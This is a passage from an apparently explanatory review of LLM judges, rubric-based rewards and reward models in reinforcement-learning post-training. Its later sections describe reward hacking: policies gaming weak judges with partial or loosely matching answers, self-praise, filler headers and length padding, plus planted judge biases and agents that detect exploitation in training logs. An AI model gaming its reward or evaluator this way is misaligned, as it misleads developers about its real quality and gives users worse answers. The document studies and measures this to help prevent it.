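| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3 | 2.8 |

Summary A's weighted score is (0.10 × 2) + (0.60 × 3) + (0.30 × 4) = 3.2. The most likely rating is 3 for both summaries, but their weighted scores differ.

GPT-4 did not output token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled each rating 20 times and used the frequencies instead. In this example, 20 samples would give each score a standard error of about 0.13. The gap of 0.4 between A and B is probably real, but a gap of 0.1 could easily be chance, and GRPO would still train on it.

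Liu and colleagues also urged caution in using such scores as rewards. When they compared news summaries by freelance writers and GPT-3.5, G-Eval scored GPT-3.5's higher on average, even among pairs where people preferred the writer's. The human raters in that collection hardly agreed with one another, so the evidence for a bias toward GPT-3.5's summaries is weak. If the bias is real, training on a judge's scores could fit a policy to the judge's biases.

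### Writing the analysis first

G-Eval's judge returns only a number. *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) found that asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings consistently raised their correlation with human ratings. Many later judges write an analysis before giving a score. Because the model generates the analysis first, a fault named there can lower the score. The analysis can also let faults in one dimension affect the score for another, a problem DimCheck tries to reduce.

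Judges such as GPT-4 cost money for every score, and their makers can change them at any time. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained an open model to do the same job. Their data contained 1,000 scoring guides, 20,000 instructions and 100,000 responses with feedback from GPT-4. The model receives an instruction, a response, a reference answer and a guide that defines each score from 1 to 5 for one criterion. It writes feedback and then a score.

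*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) extended this to comparisons between two responses. Each instruction in the original data had five responses, one for each score, which make ten pairs. The team trained one copy of a model on single ratings and another on the pairs, then merged the two copies' parameters, which in the simplest case means taking a weighted average.

The table gives Pearson correlations on 2,000 responses that both people and GPT-4 rated. Unlike rho and tau, Pearson's correlation uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

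| Judge | With human ratings | With ratings by GPT-4 (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, prompted only | 0.377 | 0.586 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.449 | 0.860 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 0.882 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 0.898 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 0.679 | 0.753 |

Training improved Prometheus 2 7B considerably over Mistral 7B, the model it is built on. But compared with the newer GPT-4, both versions of Prometheus 2 agree more with the older GPT-4's ratings and less with people's. They seem to have learned GPT-4's quirks along with its standards. Anyone who trains a policy on Prometheus's scores should therefore check the results with something other than GPT-4.

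### One output for each attribute

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every sample, and writing an analysis each time is slow. An attribute reward model returns several scores at once without a written analysis. The dataset *HelpSteer* (2023) supplied training data for such models, with human ratings of chatbot answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected a better set of ratings for *HelpSteer2*, scoring 21,362 answers from 0 to 4. At least three people rated each answer, and quality checks led the team to discard about half of the ratings. Agreement between raters in the final data was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity.

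The reward model is Llama 3 70B with one added layer, which turns the model's representation of the answer's last token into five numbers. Training minimises the squared difference between these numbers and the human ratings. Ratings put every answer on the same scale, whereas a model trained only on preferences learns which of two answers to the same prompt is better, so its scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

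For PPO, the team combined three of the five outputs:

R = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

An answer with scores of 3, 3.5 and 4 would get 1.95 + 2.8 + 1.8 = 6.55, before a rescaling that is the same for all answers. Complexity and verbosity have no weight, so the policy gets no direct reward for longer answers. These weights best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench.

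Human ratings of helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so this reward nearly counts one quality twice. Coherence ratings averaged 3.6 out of 4 and varied only half as much as the other two, so they have little influence on the reward.

PPO with this reward improved a 70-billion-parameter chat model only slightly. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 Turbo grades out of 10, rose from 7.96 to 8.13, and its answers did not get longer. On TruthfulQA, a test of choosing true statements over common misconceptions, its score fell from 0.603 to 0.563, even though correctness had the largest weight in the reward. The team suspects that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions.

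### How ArmoRM weights its outputs

With fixed weights, each dimension counts as much for a request for help with algebra as for a question about poisons. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) let the weights depend on the prompt. Their reward model, ArmoRM, produces 19 scores from a single layer on top of Llama 3 8B, trained on the ratings in eight datasets.

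A small second network, the gating network, takes the model's representation of the prompt and returns 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For example, an answer might score 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Ignoring the other scores, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for an algebra prompt would give a total of 0.75, while weights of 0.3 and 0.7 for a prompt about poisons would give 0.45. The team trained the gating network on pairs of answers, using the same preference loss as ordinary reward models.

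Most of the 19 scores tended to rise with verbosity, so positive weights alone would have favoured long answers. ArmoRM corrects each score first:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity

The team chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score was uncorrelated with verbosity across a reference collection of answers. The correlation could return if a policy in training writes answers unlike those in the collection. But the policy can't change the weights through what it writes, because the gating network never receives the answer.

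ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary preference model built on Llama 3 8B and 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. Wang, Xiong and colleagues did not use ArmoRM to train a policy, but others later did, with mixed results.

### A rubric for each prompt

The gating network changes the weights from prompt to prompt but keeps the same 19 attributes. A rubric changes the criteria too. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A judge that scores "correctness" has to work out the answer itself. The rubric for this question requires the response to recommend about 150 milliequivalents, show how the standard formula gives a total of 780, and explain that treatment begins with a partial dose because correcting the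 acidosis too fast is dangerous.

Proponents consider this specificity the main advantage of a rubric. Checking whether an answer recommends 150 milliequivalents is easier than rating its quality, so a smaller judge may be good enough. If a response gets a surprising score, a developer can look up which criteria the judge marked as met. The developer can also add a criterion or change a weight without collecting new preferences or retraining a reward model. Gunjal and colleagues describe rubrics as a middle ground between checking a final answer and ranking whole responses by preference.

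Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward in a general form. Desired criteria have positive weights and undesired ones negative weights. For each criterion k, the judge returns g_k = 1 if the criterion holds for the response and 0 if it doesn't:

R = [Σ w_k g_k over desired criteria + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) over undesired criteria] / Σ |w_k|

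The reward is the weight of the desired criteria met plus the weight of the undesired criteria avoided, divided by the total absolute weight, so it lies between 0 and 1 however many criteria a rubric has.

Suppose someone asks how to get across the river while the Mill Street bridge is closed, and the rubric has four criteria:

- The answer mentions the shuttle bus (+5).
- It says that the bridge will reopen in March (+3).
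- It says that the closure is for repairs (+2).
- It claims that pedestrians can still use the bridge (−4).

The absolute weights add up to 14.

| Answer | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bus and repairs, no false claim | (5 + 2 + 4) / 14 | 0.79 |
| Bus, March and repairs, plus the false claim | (5 + 3 + 2 + 0) / 14 | 0.71 |
| Bus only, no false claim | (5 + 4) / 14 | 0.64 |
| March and repairs only, no false claim | (3 + 2 + 4) / 14 | 0.64 |
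| "Please ask the council" | 4 / 14 | 0.29 |

The last answer scores 0.29 because it says nothing false. This does no harm under GRPO if the other answers in the group also avoid the false claim, since they all get the same 4 points. The second row is more worrying because a full answer with a false claim scores higher than a short one that is true and useful. This can happen because a rubric reward is still a weighted sum, so points gained on some criteria can offset points lost on others.

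The third and fourth answers get the same reward, although only the third tells the reader how to cross the river. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) criticise summed points partly for this reason. They instead use a statistical model from educational testing to estimate how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad ones. The model then uses the whole pattern of met and unmet criteria as evidence of quality.

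Training on a rubric with a single criterion, such as "the final answer is 42", amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that combined answer checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions and got better results than with either alone.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, built rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both working from reference answers. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The team trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO on 16 responses to each question and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

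The team compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks every criterion separately and a program adds up the weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls avoided. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives an overall rating from 1 to 10.

The overall rating produced the best policies. It also needs fewer judgements, 16 for each question instead of about 120. But the judge no longer records which criteria a response met, and the developer no longer controls the weights exactly. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as accuracy and concision, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

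The best rubric policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench than a policy trained on the judge's 1-to-10 ratings without a rubric. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. The policy was not trained on the physicians' criteria, but any response pattern that earned higher rewards from GPT-4o-mini in training could also have raised the test score. Mahmoud and colleagues later found that policies exploit this judge's errors.

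The other headline gain, up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, doesn't have this problem. The benchmark uses multiple-choice science questions, so a response can be scored just by checking the chosen option against the correct one. This gain is better evidence that the policy improved, though the benchmark can't measure the quality of a long answer.

A follow-up experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing. All the rubric policies in this table used one overall rating:

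| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Much of the benefit came from the reference answers. Giving the judge a reference without any rubric raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2 points. A rubric written without a reference scored only 0.3 points higher than the reference alone. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric policy as significantly better than the reference-based one, but a 0.3-point gap on 1,000 conversations is too small to support this.

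The details of the rubrics had a fairly small effect. In a separate comparison, the full rubrics led to a score of 37.2%. Removing the pitfalls didn't change the score, removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

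The wording of the pitfalls might also contribute. The explicit sum requires pitfalls to be phrased positively, such as "avoids misinformation", but the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric is "Does not mention the risks" of correcting too fast. A program that gave points for meeting that criterion would reward the omission.

Rubrics helped some judges more than others. With Qwen-7B as the training judge, a rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With the 14B version, it made almost no difference (24.9% and 25.0%). These results fit the claim that rubrics can make a small judge usable, but not the idea that the benefit shrinks steadily as judges grow.

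### Checklists from failed answers

In medicine and science, a reference answer can supply the criteria, but everyday chatbot requests usually don't have one. For *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had four small models of different sizes answer each instruction. Qwen2.5-72B then used those answers to list the ways a response could fail, as yes/no questions with weights from 0 to 100. The team made checklists for 130,000 real user instructions this way.

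Qwen2.5-72B also served as the judge. It scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every item, and the team averaged 25 samples of each score. Language models are poor at checking exact properties, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, so Qwen2.5-72B also wrote short programs to check such items. For these items, the final score was the average of the program's result and the judge's score.

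One example in the paper asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello, how are you doing?" Without a checklist, the judge scored both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages 100. With the checklist, it scored the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0. The program that checked for Spanish passed both responses.

Viswanathan and colleagues used the scores for direct preference optimisation, so they tested the checklist as a way to choose between answers and not as a reward in a reinforcement learning loop. They generated two answers to each instruction and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. The same procedure with other sources of preferences gave a fair comparison. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

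| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two compare its answers with another model's. Only the checklist improved scores on all five. Skywork did better than the checklist on the two comparisons, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is slightly overstated.

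The last two rows are the strongest evidence for checklists because both use the same judge. The programs explain part of the difference, but without them the checklist policy still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, compared with 70.3 for the judge alone.

IFEval is scored by programs, so its 1.3-point gain doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. The larger gains are on benchmarks that normally use judges from the GPT-4 family. Those judges are at least different from the Qwen model that chose the training pairs, so these gains are stronger evidence than the HealthBench result.

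Both reward models picked the preferred answer more often than the checklist did on most of RewardBench, but they were less reliable for training. The checklist was especially weak on RewardBench's safety questions, and Viswanathan and colleagues do not offer it as a substitute for safety training.

In early versions of the method, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, which apparently satisfied the checklist. To prevent this, the team added a maximum-weight item to every checklist for whether the response addressed the request directly and suited its context, which in effect restored a fixed dimension.

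Scoring the answers took 92 hours on eight H100 graphics cards. Using five samples per score cut this to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit.

### Rubric Anchors

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, targeted style as well as content, aiming to train away the "AI-like" tone of chatbot answers. According to a summary by Bessi (2025), they used more than 10,000 rubrics but only 5,000 training samples. Their model, Rubicon-preview, has about 30 billion parameters. It improved by 5.2 percentage points on open-ended benchmarks, especially in the humanities, and beat the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 by 2.4 points.

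*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) explains that Huang and colleagues built a bank of rubrics first, then selected or rewrote training data to match it. Gunjal and colleagues had instead started from questions and written a rubric for each. The 2026 paper also tested Rubicon-preview independently and found that it did better than its starting model on several open-ended benchmarks, most clearly on a newer version of Arena-Hard. It did worse on IFEval and another test of following exact instructions, although Huang and colleagues had reported that general abilities were preserved. A reward for expressive writing may do little to train a policy to keep to a word limit, but the test can't establish whether this caused the lower scores.

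### Who writes the rubrics

Language models wrote most of the rubrics in these experiments, because experts are expensive. For medical questions, Gunjal and colleagues found little difference between rubrics written by people and rubrics written by a model given a reference answer. The choice of model mattered somewhat less than the reference. Rubrics that six different models wrote without a reference answer led to HealthBench scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, while rubrics that o3-mini wrote with one led to 35.9%. A good reference answer often still has to come from an expert or a stronger model.

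*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment with expert-curated criteria, about seven for each of 402 prompts. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's average rubric score on 81 held-out prompts from 0.756 to 0.795 and made its answers a third shorter. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the reward was the same kind of rubric score and the researchers used those 81 prompts to choose the best checkpoint. The score on the training prompts peaked in the third pass through the data and then declined.

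These experiments don't show how frontier developers train the models they release. The policies trained with rubrics all started from open Qwen models and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. Developers have disclosed little even about older kinds of preference training. Wang, Dong and colleagues point out that Meta reported using 10 million samples for fine-tuning and preference training on Llama 3 but gave no further details. Their employer, NVIDIA, released its ratings and described its training in full, but that work used fixed attributes rather than rubrics.

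## How training exploits a judge's errors

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to supply the reward and to grade the trained policy. Mahmoud and colleagues instead used one judge to supply the reward during training and a reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) only for evaluation. The panel scored answers from the same policy against the same rubrics.

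The experiment used four GRPO training runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two on about 12,500 medical questions and two on about 19,800 science questions. Within each pair of runs, only the training judge differed. In a test before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of each. All the judges used the same rubrics and the same formula for adding up the points, so a gap between the training reward and the panel's reward on the same answers can only come from the judges.

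### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the team tested each policy on 300 questions held back from training. They then asked what share of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were false gains. For criterion k, let N_k = 1 if the judge credits it now but did not credit it at the previous checkpoint, and let J_k = 1 if all three panel members reject it. With w_k as the criterion's weight,

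exploitation rate = Σ w_k N_k J_k / Σ w_k N_k

In the Mill Street bridge example, the rubric gives 5 points for the shuttle bus, 3 for the March reopening and 2 for the repairs. At step 100, the judge credits only the repairs. At step 125, it credits all three, so 8 points are newly credited. The answer mentions the bus but says only that the bridge will reopen "in due course", and the whole panel rejects the March criterion. The exploitation rate is therefore 3/8, or 38%. It would have been 0 if even one panel member had accepted that criterion, so the measure is conservative.

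Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak judge with larger policies (the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5), the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

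The 65% rate covers only the latest gains and excludes criteria that the policy has stopped meeting, so it does not mean that 65% of the reward is false. Much of the early learning was real, since the panel's score for the weak medical policy rose by half before it began to fall.

Some of the rise in the rate could happen without the policy exploiting the judge, because a policy probably learns the easy criteria first, which would leave harder ones on which any judge makes more mistakes. This can't explain all of the rise, because the policies trained with the strong judge also learned the easy criteria and their rate did not climb.

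The panel's members agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of criteria, but they matched human experts much less closely. On a separate set of graded answers, they scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally. Some of the panel's unanimous rejections must therefore be wrong. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was about as close to the experts as the panel, with a score of 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored about 75.

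For this reason the HealthBench results matter. Physicians wrote those rubrics, and a different model, GPT-4.1, did the grading. The table shows the medical runs, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training step | Panel's score, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
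| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, but the judge's own scores did not show the decline. (Mahmoud and colleagues report a 25% loss, but their scores imply 19%.) The best checkpoint trained with the weak judge still improved three-quarters as much as the best one trained with the strong judge.

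### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described the judge's mistake in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. The shares below are theirs, and the examples are invented:

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
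| Full credit for part of a criterion | 36.0% | Says that the bridge is closed for repairs and reopens in March | The bridge is closed for repairs |
| Credit for something implied | 34.6% | Says that pedestrians cannot cross | The bridge is closed |
| Credit for a loose match | 29.4% | Says that the shuttle bus is free | Public transport is available |

The judge already had instructions to credit a criterion only if every part was met, so stricter wording may not help much with the first type. Splitting each compound criterion into separate ones might help, though the experiment did not test this.

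The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. This suggests that the policy was learning generally to write text that comes close to meeting criteria, since a single trick, such as a particular phrase, should have increased the share of one type. If so, the problem would be hard to fix by banning particular phrases.

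### The same pattern with other policies

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained newer Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results. On the hardest HealthBench conversations, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. By then the policy was filling its answers with repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

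These studies still rely on one language model to correct another. Mathematics avoids this because the right answer is known. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school-level word problems. A frozen judge assessed whether each solution was right without seeing the correct answer. The reward came from the judge's relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No", much as in UniEval.

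In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their total as 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave this solution a reward of 0.82 out of 1.

In 12 pairings of policy and judge, no policy's average accuracy on new problems rose by more than 4 percentage points, although the judge's acceptance rate kept rising in every pairing where Wang recorded it. In the worst case, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 62% to 100% while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang used correct answers to set the reward instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by about 5 points. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even then, so the judge explains the collapses in accuracy but not the smaller policy's failure to improve. Wang used no KL penalty, which probably made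 the collapses more likely.

A judge's accuracy before training gave some warning of how badly things would go. Wang measured it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. These three judges, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained the smaller policy:

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
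|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% |

The order is the same in every column but one, where the difference is a single point. The judges ended up far apart even though they started with similar accuracy. Across all 12 pairings, the correlation between AUC and the depth of the exploitation was −0.69, but the plausible range is −0.94 to −0.14, so AUC is at best a rough guide.

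### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which errors a judge will make. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting the errors themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric and a second checks for a particular feature, such as self-praise. The policy's reward is

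R = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. The policy receives only the total, but the researchers can follow the two parts separately.

They trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions and to answer health questions, with four planted preferences for each task. Exploitation developed in six of the eight runs. They defined its start as the step by which both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among top-scoring answers had passed set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

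| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm or reassuring tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Closing phrases such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | "Empower" and related words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. Suppose 40% of good answers and 25% of bad ones end with a friendly phrase. The odds are 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 for good answers and 0.25/0.75 = 0.33 for bad ones, so the ratio is 2. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers.

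Features with higher odds ratios generally took hold sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces everything in a successful answer, so a feature that often accompanies success spreads even before the policy benefits much from the bonus. Self-praise was more common in weak answers, so the rubric score discouraged it at first. This pattern is only suggestive because there were just six runs, and the odds ratio doesn't account for how common a feature is. In the two runs without exploitation, the planted features were a warm tone in instruction tasks and a fixed structure in health answers. The team thinks both were so rare that the policy hardly ever received the bonus.

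Once a policy has found a bias, how fast it exploits it seems to depend on how hard the feature is to write. In five of the six runs, all except the one with the three-part structure, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after the onset. When asked to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time with the three-part structure but at least 95% of the time with the others. Changing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0 made little difference to the speed of exploitation.

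Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. Training with an unbiased judge raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On a test of following instructions, the score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 with the unbiased judge and fell to 23.7 with the bonus. A developer who sees no exploitation in the first 400 steps therefore can't assume that none will appear later.

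A bonus of 0.5 is large, given that the team counted any rubric score above 0.5 as a success. Natural biases are probably smaller and overlap, so these onset steps are a poor guide to when exploitation would begin in an ordinary run.

### Finding the onset in training logs

CHERRL records when exploitation began, so researchers can also use it to test detection methods. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards in the training logs, but not the bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, measures how often the suspected feature occurs, and narrows down the step at which it began to spread.

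They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simple monitor that examined three answers, along with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 fixed steps. The error is the total number of steps by which the estimates fell outside the range of plausible onsets:

| Detector | Runs detected | Total error (steps) | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 11 | $0.05 |
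| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 80 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 86 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 224 | $1.56 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 of 6 | 172 | $0.003 |

The fixed monitor did poorly because a single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks harmless, and the pattern becomes visible only when nearly every answer ends that way. Most of the error for Claude Opus came from one run, in which it misidentified ordinary formatting as the start of the exploitation.

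All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features also leave obvious traces in the text, unlike an answer that gets credit for meeting half of a compound criterion. It is unclear whether an agent reading the logs would notice a gradual increase in such answers.

### When an audit misjudges the judge

A developer could keep testing the judge on the policy's latest answers and retrain it if its accuracy falls. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that this can backfire when each judge covers only one part of quality.

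In one of their examples, a solution to a maths problem succeeds only if the final answer is correct and appears in a box. One judge checks just the box. Its developer measures its AUC against overall success, perhaps because those labels are easier to get. If q is the share of failed solutions that do have a box, then

AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

A_own is the judge's AUC when the failures lack a box, and A_cross is its AUC when the failures have a box but a wrong answer. A judge that scores only whether a box is present can't distinguish these wrong answers from correct ones, so its A_cross is about 0.5.

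Before training, q was 0.16, and the AUC was 0.84 × 0.997 + 0.16 × 0.507 = 0.92. After training, the policy had improved so much that nearly every solution had a box, and q was 0.96. The AUC fell to 0.51, close to chance, because the sample contained hardly any of the failures this judge was meant to catch. The judge still detected missing boxes almost perfectly, and even a flawless judge of boxes would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52.

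Retraining the judge in response can make it worse. In another experiment, language models designed programs for analysing heart signals, and a small classifier checked whether each program fitted within limits on time and memory. The classifier was almost perfect. After Cieślak and Łubiński retrained it on the improved policy's output, with overall success as the label, its AUC for checking the limits fell to about 0.9 for one type of classifier and to between 0.5 and 0.6 for another. Using the correct labels prevented most of this drop but not all of it, because the new data contained too few violations to learn from. Adding older outputs, which included violations, kept the AUC at 1.00.

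They did not retrain a judge as large as a language model, so the harm may differ in size for a judge that large. But the arithmetic applies to any rubric criterion that a policy has nearly mastered. Mahmoud and colleagues avoid the problem in their measurements by comparing the judge with the panel on each criterion separately.

A judge is easiest to audit directly on tasks that have an answer key. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a frozen judge on 25,600 answers from the policy in each training run. The judge's probabilities of correctness differed from the actual rates by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. The average reward it gave never exceeded the policy's actual accuracy.

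An audit should also separate consistent errors from random ones. Huang, Li and colleagues (*SetGRPO*, 2026) had the same judge score the same answers twice and found that the two sets of scores could push the policy in opposite directions. This noise makes training less efficient, but the policy can't learn to exploit it because the errors don't recur.

### Better judges and their cost

The most obvious remedy is a more accurate judge. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B cut the exploitation rate to well under half and prevented most of the late decline on HealthBench. But a judge has to score every answer in training. The medical run needed about a million judgements, with 16 answers to each question and five passes through the data. If each judgement used 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, GPT-4o-mini would cost about $1,000 at the prices Yang and colleagues give, and Claude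 Sonnet 4.6 about $24,000.

Size and price are unreliable guides to accuracy, however. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidates with the panel before training. The false credits and false refusals are percentages of all the medical criteria checked:

| Judge | Agreement, medical | False credits | False refusals | Agreement, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 92.1% |
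| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 67.5% |

GPT-OSS-20B has a sixth of the larger model's parameters and was almost as accurate, though the team did not use it for training. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave credit far too often. False credits are more dangerous than wrongly withheld ones, because a policy can raise its reward by writing text that earns more of them.

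*QUBRIC* (2026) compared judges in training. A judge with 32 billion parameters was competitive with one of 235 billion and with a version of Claude Sonnet. Claude favoured longer answers, so more of the policy's outputs hit the length limit.

Even an accurate judge makes errors that training can exploit. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel unanimously rejected between 15% and 28% of the newly credited criteria. According to Wang's summary of *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with judges that reason before scoring also scored well with a stronger judge, partly by writing text that misled it. If exploits can carry over from one judge to another, a reference panel may miss some of them.

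### Stopping before the decline

If a cheap judge is useful at first and harmful later, a developer can stop training at the turning point. The developer cannot find that point from the training reward, and using a strong panel to find it is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, a signal that requires no judge.

The policy answers each test question with the rubric included in its instructions. The program then calculates how probable the same policy would find that answer with and without the rubric:

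Δ = average of [ℓ_prompt(o) − ℓ_rubric(o)]

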